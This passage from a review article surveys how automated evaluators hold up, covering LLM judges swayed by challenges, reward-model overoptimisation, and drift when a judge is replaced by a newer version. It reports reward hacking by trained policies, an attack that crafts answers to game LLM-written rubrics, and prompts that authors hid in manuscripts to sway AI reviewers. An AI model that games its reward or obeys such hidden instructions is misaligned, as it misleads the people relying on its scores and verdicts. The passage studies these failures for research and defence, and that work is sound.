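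Flipping a picture upside down raised the scores of all five by about 6 to 8 per cent. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7 to 9 per cent. Captions such as "There is a bed" are equally true before and after these changes. Three annotators looked at each of 480 pairs with altered pictures or captions. Most annotators found both versions acceptable in 97 per cent of pairs, and most had no preference in 97 per cent.

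Changes to the captions are harder to assess. "There is an African bed" includes a detail that the photograph doesn't show, so a lower score could be reasonable. But "American" and "European" are no better supported, and they raised CLIPScore by about 1 per cent, while "African" lowered it by about 7. "Cheap" raised the score by about 2 per cent and "expensive" lowered it by about 6, but that comparison is harder to interpret because a photograph can contain some evidence of what an object costs.

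If a change to the input moved every score by the same amount, rankings would stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated how often a change would reverse the order of two captioning systems whose average scores differed by 0.7 per cent. The highest estimates were around 37 per cent. For CLIPScore, moving the object reversed 36 per cent of comparisons, flipping the picture reversed 28 per cent, and cultural adjectives reversed 16 per cent. These estimates compare the two systems one image at a time, so they don't mean that rankings on a leaderboard averaged over thousands of images would change a third of the time.

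Agarwal and colleagues propose "invariance-calibrated scoring", which measures how much each score moves under the test changes and subtracts a multiple of that movement. This roughly halved the metrics' sensitivity and made reversals less common. Despite its name, the method does not turn scores into probabilities. It can change rankings because it uses more information than the score alone.

### Verdicts under challenge

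Some LLM judges repeat a verdict reliably until someone disputes it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to compare 100 pairs of answers and then continued the conversation. Repeating the original request changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When the next message favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49 per cent of verdicts changed. Appeals to authority had the largest effect, changing 74 per cent.

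The answers stayed the same throughout, but a judge should still change its verdict if a challenge contains a good argument. Human preferences, available for 86 of the pairs, help separate justified reversals from unjustified ones. The judges reversed 54 per cent of their wrong verdicts and 45 per cent of their right ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Because about two thirds of the first verdicts were right, most reversals (64 per cent) moved away from the human preference.

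In a second experiment, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenge would favour without regard to the judge's first verdict, and 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed. The favoured answer won 49.4 per cent of the time after the challenge, compared with 51.3 per cent after a neutral request. These figures imply that the judges changed about 21 per cent of the verdicts that the challenge supported and 18 per cent of those it opposed. They seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to which answer the challenge favoured. The 18 per cent is far below the 49 per cent in the first experiment, so the size of the effect must depend heavily on the procedure.

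Newer models may be harder to sway. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-4 gave the expert's wrong answer 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 16 per cent and GPT-5 4 per cent. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the trend suggests results for GPT-4o may overstate the problem in current judges.

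### Calibration and invariance in the same model

Several experiments measure both a model's confidence and its sensitivity to changes in the input. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that an image classifier's predictions are more likely to be poorly calibrated on inputs where a small change can easily make it wrong. They softened the training labels for such inputs so that the network learned to be less certain about them. This improved calibration, even under distribution shift.

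But good calibration on unaltered images does not protect a classifier's confidence from deliberate changes to those images. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker can corrupt the confidence without reducing accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 50 verdicts a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and another 50 a confidence of 0.7, of which 35 are right. If small changes to the images swap the two confidence levels without changing any verdict, accuracy is still 80 per cent and average confidence is still 0.8. But the ECE rises from 0 to 0.2, and a user who accepts only verdicts at 0.9 now gets 70 per cent right instead of 90. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot repair this, because it preserves the order of the confidence levels and the less reliable verdicts now have the higher confidence.

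Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, also found that attacks can significantly harm calibration. They derived worst-case bounds on the Brier score and approximate bounds on the ECE, and showed that training a classifier on such attacks can improve its calibration.

These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues. Fragile inputs tend to have unreliable confidence, so work on either problem can help with the other.

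An input that misleads a language model can also raise its confidence in the wrong answer. When GPT-4 adopted an expert's false answer, its average confidence was 95 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the correct answers it had given without the expert's claim. Celebi and colleagues calculated both averages after softening the confidence scores with a temperature of 2. GPT-4.1 adopted the false answer only 10 per cent of the time. The claim raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4.

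The most direct comparison for LLM judges comes from the experiment by Li, Li and colleagues described earlier. Temperature scaling, which changed only the scores, improved Gemma's calibration but not the consistency of its verdicts, while reinforcement learning, which changed the judge itself, improved both.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* compared its group-based correction, CaLLM, with methods that apply one correction to all scores. CaLLM left smaller errors related to position, length and model family in all 14 combinations of data set and bias. On RewardBench, two methods designed for position bias reduced position errors further. One averages the judge's confidence over both orders of the answers, and the other interleaves the two answers in the prompt. CaLLM outperformed both once it was given explicit information about position. The experiment did not count reversed verdicts.

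One practical obstacle to joint studies is the lack of access to token probabilities. Norman and colleagues left out ECE and the Brier score because most providers in their study did not make these probabilities available. Testers can ask a judge to state its confidence instead, but that may reveal little about which verdicts are likely to change under challenge. Dutta and Moharir's two judges stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 every time, so there were no low-confidence verdicts to set aside. Disagreement between the judges was a more useful warning. Under challenge, 43 per cent of verdicts changed on pairs where the judges had agreed, and 75 per cent changed where they had disagreed.

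## Experiments that train or select against the evaluator

In most of the experiments above, testers chose the changes in advance. Training and best-of-n selection favour whatever raises the score, including changes that nobody thought to test. Several research groups have measured what happens to true quality as the model being trained, called the policy, earns higher scores. In some of these experiments, the evaluator was well calibrated at the start.

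### What recalibration changes in selection and training

As shown earlier, a strictly increasing recalibration, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, never changes which candidate wins best-of-n selection, only the probability reported for the winner. A user can still use that probability, for example by sending every winner below 0.9 to a human checker.

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score serves as the reward, and engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π is the policy, π₀ the starting model and r the reward, training maximises

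average r − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing the reward by T turns the exponent into r/(Tβ), which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty β by T. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 2 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first answer 88 per cent of the time. With T = 2 this falls to 73 per cent, as it would with β = 2 and no temperature. An offset has no effect, because it multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor. Engineers who tune β by trial and error will therefore find the same policies with or without temperature scaling, but at different values of β.

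Some training methods remove even this effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Halving all four rewards gives the same result, so T cancels.

Training on the probability σ(r) instead of the raw score r changes the objective. Suppose one policy always writes answers with a logit of 2, while another's answers have a logit of 6 half the time and −1 the other half. The second has the higher mean logit (2.5 against 2), but the first has the higher mean probability (0.88 against 0.63). The sigmoid also limits what a policy can gain from extreme scores, since raising a logit from 6 to 10 adds only about 0.002 to the probability. Temperature and offset now affect the objective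 too, because they determine where the sigmoid flattens. But the sigmoid preserves the order of the answers, so if a manipulated answer has the highest score on some prompt, an unconstrained policy still gains most by producing it.

### Preference models that started out calibrated

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained reward models, which they call preference models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To check calibration, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference Δ between the two scores and compared the share of correct rankings with the predicted share, σ(Δ). Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues inferred that if training robustly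 reached a given reward, people would prefer the trained policy at a predictable rate, but only for scores within the range they had tested.

They then tested what happens as training pushes scores higher. They split the comparisons into two halves, trained a separate preference model on each, trained policies against the first model and scored those policies with the second. Both scores should rise together if a policy is really improving, and they did for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the policy a higher average score than the second did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. The test can miss faults that both models share, so it probably understates the problem.

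Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy from different stages of training. The preference model's scores considerably overestimated the later versions' Elo ratings, which summarise how often people preferred one version to another. Much of the gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to compute the scores. Bai and colleagues tested whether the size of the scores also contributed by recalculating the ratings using only the model's choice in each pair. This made no significant difference. A strictly increasing recalibration leaves every such choice unchanged, so it could not have closed the rest of the gap.

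At an earlier stage of the project, many policies had the obvious fault of recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the preference model had been trained on few examples, while their helpfulness scores were still well within that range.

As a remedy, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of the latest policies' answers roughly every week and retrained the preference model. They tested this with two data sets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from early models, and the other also included answers from later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second data set.

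### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring the fall in true quality takes many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against a proxy, the gold score typically rose at first and later fell.

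They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n. The gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty above). The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the formula gives these values.

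| Candidates | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 3.89 | 0.86 |

In this example, searching ten million candidates gives a slightly worse answer than searching ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. β was smaller for larger proxies, so quality fell more slowly.

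The proxies in these experiments were miscalibrated because the gold model had marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred even when the two were almost tied. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled each proxy's logits to minimise the log loss on held-out pairs with graded labels, which amounts to temperature scaling. They point out that this does not affect best-of-n at all, and they expected no real effect on reinforcement learning because their optimiser adjusts to the scale of the loss. A fitted temperature doesn't guarantee good calibration, but no other temperature would have changed the best-of-n winners either.

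Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score, and it acted like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Dividing the reward by T is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by T, so temperature scaling would presumably also only stop training at a different point on the same curve.

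Choosing the highest proxy score remains the best strategy when the proxy and the true value are jointly normal, so normally distributed noise alone could not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping. The selection result for calibrated scores assumes that candidates come from the calibration distribution, which excludes such cases.

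The gold model is itself only a learned evaluator, so the curves don't capture any mismatch between its scores and what people want.

### More data, better samples and deliberate attacks

Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

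How far a policy can safely move depends on how many comparisons the evaluator has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

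σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the starting model therefore stops helping once K reaches roughly log(pM). More data helps only slowly. If p = 1 and K is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by just 38 per cent.

The bound applies to any policy trained from those comparisons, however engineers fit the reward model, so rescaling the scores with the same comparisons cannot avoid it. The paper also reports a test of the predicted pattern, using proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gains.

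New labels add information, but their value depends on which answers people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies ways to correct the evaluator before training, such as revising an LLM judge's grading rules using human-labelled examples. The paper calls this recalibration, but unlike the rescaling methods described earlier, it can change which answer scores higher. In tests on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking persisted when the evaluator was corrected with labelled answers from the current model. Correcting it with a different selection of answers, which the paper calls envelope samples, reduced reward hacking. One likely reason is that answers with undeserved high scores can be rare before training and common after it, so a sample from the current model contains few of them.

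A capable attacker can find such answers without training. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models write grading rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. They showed each rubric to a strong language model and asked it for the answer that would score highest. One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence contained no prevention trials. One criterion in a generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

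Across 11 rubric-writing models, the attacker succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of 150 questions. These rates depend heavily on the procedure for deciding whether an answer is dishonest. For one model's rubrics on 45 harder questions, three versions of that procedure gave success rates of 33, 76 and 67 per cent for identical answers and scores. On the same 45 questions, the attacker never succeeded against rubrics written from a list of the claims the evidence did and did not permit.

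### A calibrated reward with no sign of hacking

The best evidence that a calibrated evaluator can withstand training comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the evaluator. The evaluator is a language model with about 27 billion parameters and an added output layer that takes a question with listed options and returns a probability for each. They asked it whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, without showing it the reference answer. They averaged its probability over both orders of the options and then applied Platt scaling, in line with the proof that averaged forecasts need recalibration. They fitted the two Platt parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed during training.

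The experiment trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the policy for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. It used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the reward affected the updates. It compared four rewards under otherwise identical settings. One was a coin toss, to catch gains that come from the training procedure itself, and another was the answer key. The other two were judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, one with decision training and one without. The judge without it, called the "softmax judge", had its probability read from the next word, then averaged and recalibrated in the same way as the other judge's. The test was MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, graded against reference answers.

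| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | – |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | – |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated reward did practically as well as the answer key. Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy and did not drift upward. The average answer grew from 837 tokens to 1,056, but answers grew by about the same amount under the answer key, so the extra length was probably not a way of exploiting the evaluator. A reward can therefore remain reasonably calibrated while a policy trains on it.

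It is less clear how much calibration contributed, because no run used the same evaluator without Platt scaling. Platt scaling fitted a slope of 1.04 and an offset of −0.56, which turn a raw score of 0.9 into 0.85 and leave every ranking unchanged. The softmax judge's ECE was nearly twice as high, even after the same recalibration with the same labels. Yet it showed no sign of hacking either, since its average score stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth. The policy trained with it was 1.3 points worse, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 points better to 3.1 points worse, so Agnihotri and Kapoor don't claim that their reward trains a better policy.

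Both judges also separated right answers from wrong ones very well on the policy's own samples, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.943, which may be the main reason neither failed. A final answer in mathematics is also hard to fake, and the policy was much smaller than the judge. The training was short too. Bai and colleagues saw their two preference models diverge only after about 150,000 samples, six times as many as in this experiment, although the models and tasks were very different. Agnihotri and Kapoor also ran each reward with only one random seed.

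Calibration failed on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The evaluator's average predicted probability that an answer was correct was 0.28 on these problems, but only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. The reward in this run also gave partial credit for sound steps before the first error. Accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for training with the answer key, but one seed is too few to establish that gap. The share of wrong answers that the evaluator judged correct stayed at 9 to 10 per cent throughout, so the policy does not seem to have learned to fool it.

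A change in the base rate of correct answers would explain much of the overconfidence. About 36 per cent of the calibration answers were correct. The share was lower on the hard problems, where the probabilities were too high. On the full set, the starting model solved more than two thirds of the problems in at least half its attempts, and the probabilities were slightly too low. Both errors are in the direction predicted by Elkan's rule. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

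Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, trained a reward model to predict how much better an answer is than expected for its prompt. On a public data set, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.7 to 3.5 per cent with almost no change in ranking accuracy. The paper also reports more stable training and higher win rates, but these may not have come from better calibration, because the method also kept scores for different tasks, such as programming and question answering, within a common range.

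### Correcting one bias at a time

When engineers know which feature an evaluator overrates, they can correct for it directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended random confidence statements to the answers in RewardBench. When two copies of an answer differed only in stated confidence, reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. This preference may explain why language models in their study stated higher confidence after training on human preferences than before.

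They tried two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, computes the reward r for the bare answer, and adjusts it to

r + 2 × (r − recent average reward) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the recent average is 1.0, an answer with r = 1.5 earns 1.9 when the policy states 0.9 and 1.2 when it states 0.2. An answer with r = 0.5 earns 0.1 and 0.8.

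Across six question sets and two model families, both remedies gave lower ECE than ordinary training, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first remedy lowered one model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. These ECE figures measure the calibration of the policy's stated confidence, not of the reward model's probabilities. The second remedy's reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so in principle a policy earns the most by stating 1 whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0 otherwise. The Brier reward described earlier avoids this problem.

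Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that included a length penalty. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty levels.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
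| Accuracy on free-form trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | unchanged | unchanged |

With a length penalty, the policy gave shorter answers, as intended, but became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalizing length discourages hedging, which takes extra words.

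They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this outcome. A correction can improve true quality without strengthening another bias, improve it while strengthening one, strengthen one with no gain in quality, or simply reduce quality. They construct a case for each outcome, using the same evaluator, correction, true reward and test answers in all four and changing only the starting model. Every measure computed on the test answers, including ranking accuracy and calibration, is therefore identical across the four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer.

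A trained policy depends on its starting model as well as on the reward. Suppose a corrected evaluator rewards both correctness and a confident tone. If the starting model always writes in the same tone, training can only make its answers more correct. If its tone varies, training may make the tone more confident instead. The test answers are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to predict which will happen. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that test scores usually mislead.

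Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testers can tell the outcomes apart if they examine answers from policies trained with the old and the new evaluator as well. The testers must measure true quality and every bias on a chosen list, and they will miss any bias not on it. None of the 30 published corrections Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all this evidence.

They retested one of these corrections, which estimates how reward varies with length and removes the trend. Across the pooled prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But users compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of those four, the new preference was stronger than the original association with length. Similarly, an evaluator can be calibrated overall and still misrank the answers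 to a single prompt in best-of-n selection.

### Calibrated feedback without retraining

Feedback can also steer a system whose underlying model stays fixed. In *Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026), a language-model agent chooses among 11 strategies, each with a weight that determines how often the agent uses it. An LLM judge compares the agent's answer with a baseline answer. A win multiplies the strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96, so the judge's preferences gradually shape the agent's choices. In the calibrated version, the judge states a probability c that the agent's answer is better, and the weight changes by 0.08 × (2c − 1), so a probability near 0.5 has almost no effect.

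Liu measured how much earlier feedback on text tasks still affected the weights after feedback on descriptions of visual tasks, and then the reverse. Over five seeds, this "coupling coefficient" fell from 0.92 to 0.74 when the text tasks came first and from 1.58 to 0.81 when the visual tasks came first.

The result is weak evidence for calibration. The paper gives the judge as GLM5.2 in some places and GPT-4o in others, and the reduction as both 20–49 per cent and 23–31 per cent. The calibration used isotonic regression on the ten most recent judgments, far fewer than that method needs. When adding calibration, Liu also changed the prompt and the update rule. For a strategy with an equal share of the weight, about 0.09, a win adds 0.007 under the old rule, while a fully confident judgment adds 0.08 under the new one. Such large steps could overwrite the effects of earlier feedback, and this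 alone might lower the coefficient.

A control experiment supports the suspicion that the update rule caused much of the reduction. When wins and losses changed the weights by equal percentages, the coefficient in the second direction fell from 1.58 to 1.02 without any calibration, about 70 per cent of the total reduction. Liu did not measure whether the agent's answers improved. A judge that gave 0.5 to every comparison would leave the weights unchanged and bring the coefficient to zero, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

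## What has been seen in evaluators in use

In the experiments above, researchers usually had correct labels or a second evaluator to approximate true quality. Conferences, leaderboards and schools often have neither. When people try to raise a score, or a supplier replaces the evaluator, the organisation seldom knows how well calibrated the evaluator was beforehand.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

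In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints with hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. Nature then found 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Their authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned that authors were hiding prompts for LLM reviewers in their papers after it had chosen its papers for 2025. A statement in ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls the practice scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use LLMs to write their reviews. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They did not reject these papers, because the conference was about a week away, but they reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee. Under the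 stricter rules now in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, an author of such a paper can lose all their submissions, whether or not every co-author knew.

Conferences have also acted against reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML identified 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by reviewers who had used LLMs after agreeing not to. It rejected 497 papers because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. In 2026 NeurIPS adopted a similar check, which uses hidden text that the organisers add to papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer thought the authors had written this text and at first rejected the paper. Some researchers object that the check erodes trust, while ICML's scientific integrity chair reports overwhelming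 support for it.

Nobody could have known the calibration of the AI reviewers that the hidden instructions targeted. ICML 2025 banned any use of them, so the organisers did not know which models reviewers used or how they prompted them. The 2026 chairs did not judge the quality of the reviews they removed.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It sorted papers by the rating in one human review and compared the remaining reviews. Reviews written entirely by LLMs had substantially higher scores than human reviews at every level of quality, and their scores hardly rose with quality. Their reported confidence was also nearly the same every time, so an editor could not have used it to decide which reviews to distrust.

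It is also unclear whether hidden instructions got any paper accepted. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, points out that when a score changes but the content does not, this shows only that the evaluator is sensitive. The conference might have made the same decision anyway.

### Peer reviews polished by AI

Researchers have also built LLM judges that score peer reviews for qualities such as depth and constructiveness. A reviewer could try to raise their score by having a language model polish the wording. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found indirect evidence from real conferences that LLM help improves the form of reviews more than their analytical rigour.

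*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) measured how polishing a review affects its score. It scored 674 human reviews and 4,044 LLM rewrites that kept their judgments and arguments, using 29 metrics meant to capture substance. Scores changed significantly on 23 of the metrics, and only six met the paper's criterion for robustness.

An earlier draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover* reports that annotators compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals and judged in 94 per cent of their answers that both versions would give an author equivalent feedback. Rewriting raised one overall score by an average of 5.6 points out of 100, but it lowered a score for analytical depth by 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, perhaps because that metric compares each review with a human-written one.

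A metric counted as robust if its average change was clearly smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. This test reveals little about how much the metric changed for individual reviews. A count of the insights in a review passed with an average change of −0.4, although the standard deviation was 5.3. Large rises and falls nearly cancelled, as they did for the evaluator that read only the first paragraph.

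The paper did not measure calibration, which would be hard to do for most of these metrics. No one can check a constructiveness score of 4 out of 5 without first choosing an outcome it should predict, such as whether authors found the review useful.

### Length and style on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and AlpacaEval ranks them by an LLM judge's verdicts. On both, longer answers tended to win, so a developer could climb the ranking by making a model wordier. Both leaderboards introduced statistical corrections in 2024. In a simple version, the analyst adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

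P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γd),

where r_A and r_B are the two models' ratings, d is the difference in length between their answers, and γ is fitted to the votes. The corrected ranking uses only the ratings, as if all answers had the same length. Chatbot Arena's correction also has terms for headings, lists and bold text.

If models A and B have equal length-corrected ratings, A's answers are always one unit longer, and the length coefficient γ is 0.4, people prefer A in σ(0.4), or about 60 per cent, of comparisons. The corrected ratings imply 50 per cent, so as a forecast of real votes they are miscalibrated by about ten percentage points. This gap is deliberate, because the corrected figure estimates how people would vote if the answers were equally long. Analysts can check that estimate directly only on pairs whose lengths happen to match.

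The correction assumes that length has the same effect in every comparison. If some longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the correction removes part of the credit they deserve. It also covers only the features the analyst lists, so a developer could still gain from an unlisted one, such as a confident tone.

On a leaderboard with an LLM judge, γ describes one particular judge. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) observes that changing the judge model shifts the rankings and adjusting the prompt moves the scores. In one benchmark it discusses, the judge's reliability on 30 scenarios was 0.61, while agreement between human experts was 0.74 to 0.82. It warns that a drifting judge cannot be detected unless some part of the leaderboard does not depend on the judge.

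### When a new version replaces the judge

A calibration map fitted to one version of a judge can be wrong for the next. Suppose engineers fit σ(z − 1) to the old version's logits, so an answer with a logit of 2 gets a probability of 0.73. If the new version adds 0.8 to every logit, the old map gives the same answer a probability of 0.86. Changing the offset from −1 to −1.8 restores the correct value. The sensitivity and specificity used to correct a pass rate also apply only to the version they were measured on.

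Scores can shift substantially when a judge is replaced by a newer version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive versions of several judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed by 19 to 133 points across the five comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen scores fall steeply even though the writing had not changed. The old version may not remain available, as happened with Sonnet 4 during the study.

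Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish a shifted scale from two more serious changes. If the new version of a judge ranks items differently, no function of the old scores can reproduce the new ones. For example, two proposals that both scored 6 before might now score 5 and 8. If the new version gives almost everything the same score, it can no longer tell items apart.

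They tested three replacements on a fixed pool of machine learning research proposals. The table shows how much of the top 30 per cent changed, and by how much this exceeded the change between two runs of the same version.

| Replacement | Average shift, in standard deviations | Top 30% that changed | Excess over repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
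| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma had the smallest average shift but the largest excess change in who was selected. Its new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Stretching the scale could also produce that pattern, but would not have changed the ranking. The new version also separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old one, so an old calibration map can fail because the judge has improved.

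Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, yet it still wrote specific comments on each one and listed more defects in the flawed proposals. Refitting a calibration map would give nearly every proposal the base rate, so the judge would have a low ECE but be useless for telling proposals apart. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version worked normally on code reviews.

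Recalibrating on new labels can correct part of the error. In Sunkavalli's study, adjusting each Sonnet version to 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the apparent decline. Across all 12 judges, however, this kind of correction reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges, put 57 per cent of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark before the correction and 26 per cent after it. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. After isotonic regression on 48 proposals, disagreement about which of the others passed a threshold fell from 33 to 19 per cent.

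A calibration map fitted to one release of an evaluator may not hold for the next, even if accuracy stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable difference in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model. The study did not measure calibration, and confidence could have changed without affecting accuracy, which depends only on the verdicts. The newest release, M2.7, reversed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate among the MiniMax releases.

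Users can detect a change in a judge by having it rescore a fixed set of items. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses human-labeled items to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it evaluates, including cases where only the scoring instructions have become stricter. Sunkavalli estimates that 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five version shifts, but that the smallest would take about 100.

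A calibration map can also fail when the judge stays the same but the type of question changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling to their softmax judge on mathematics answers, then applied it to four other kinds of question. The judge's ECE rose on all four, and on instruction-following tasks it rose from 0.20 to 0.30.

### What developers disclose

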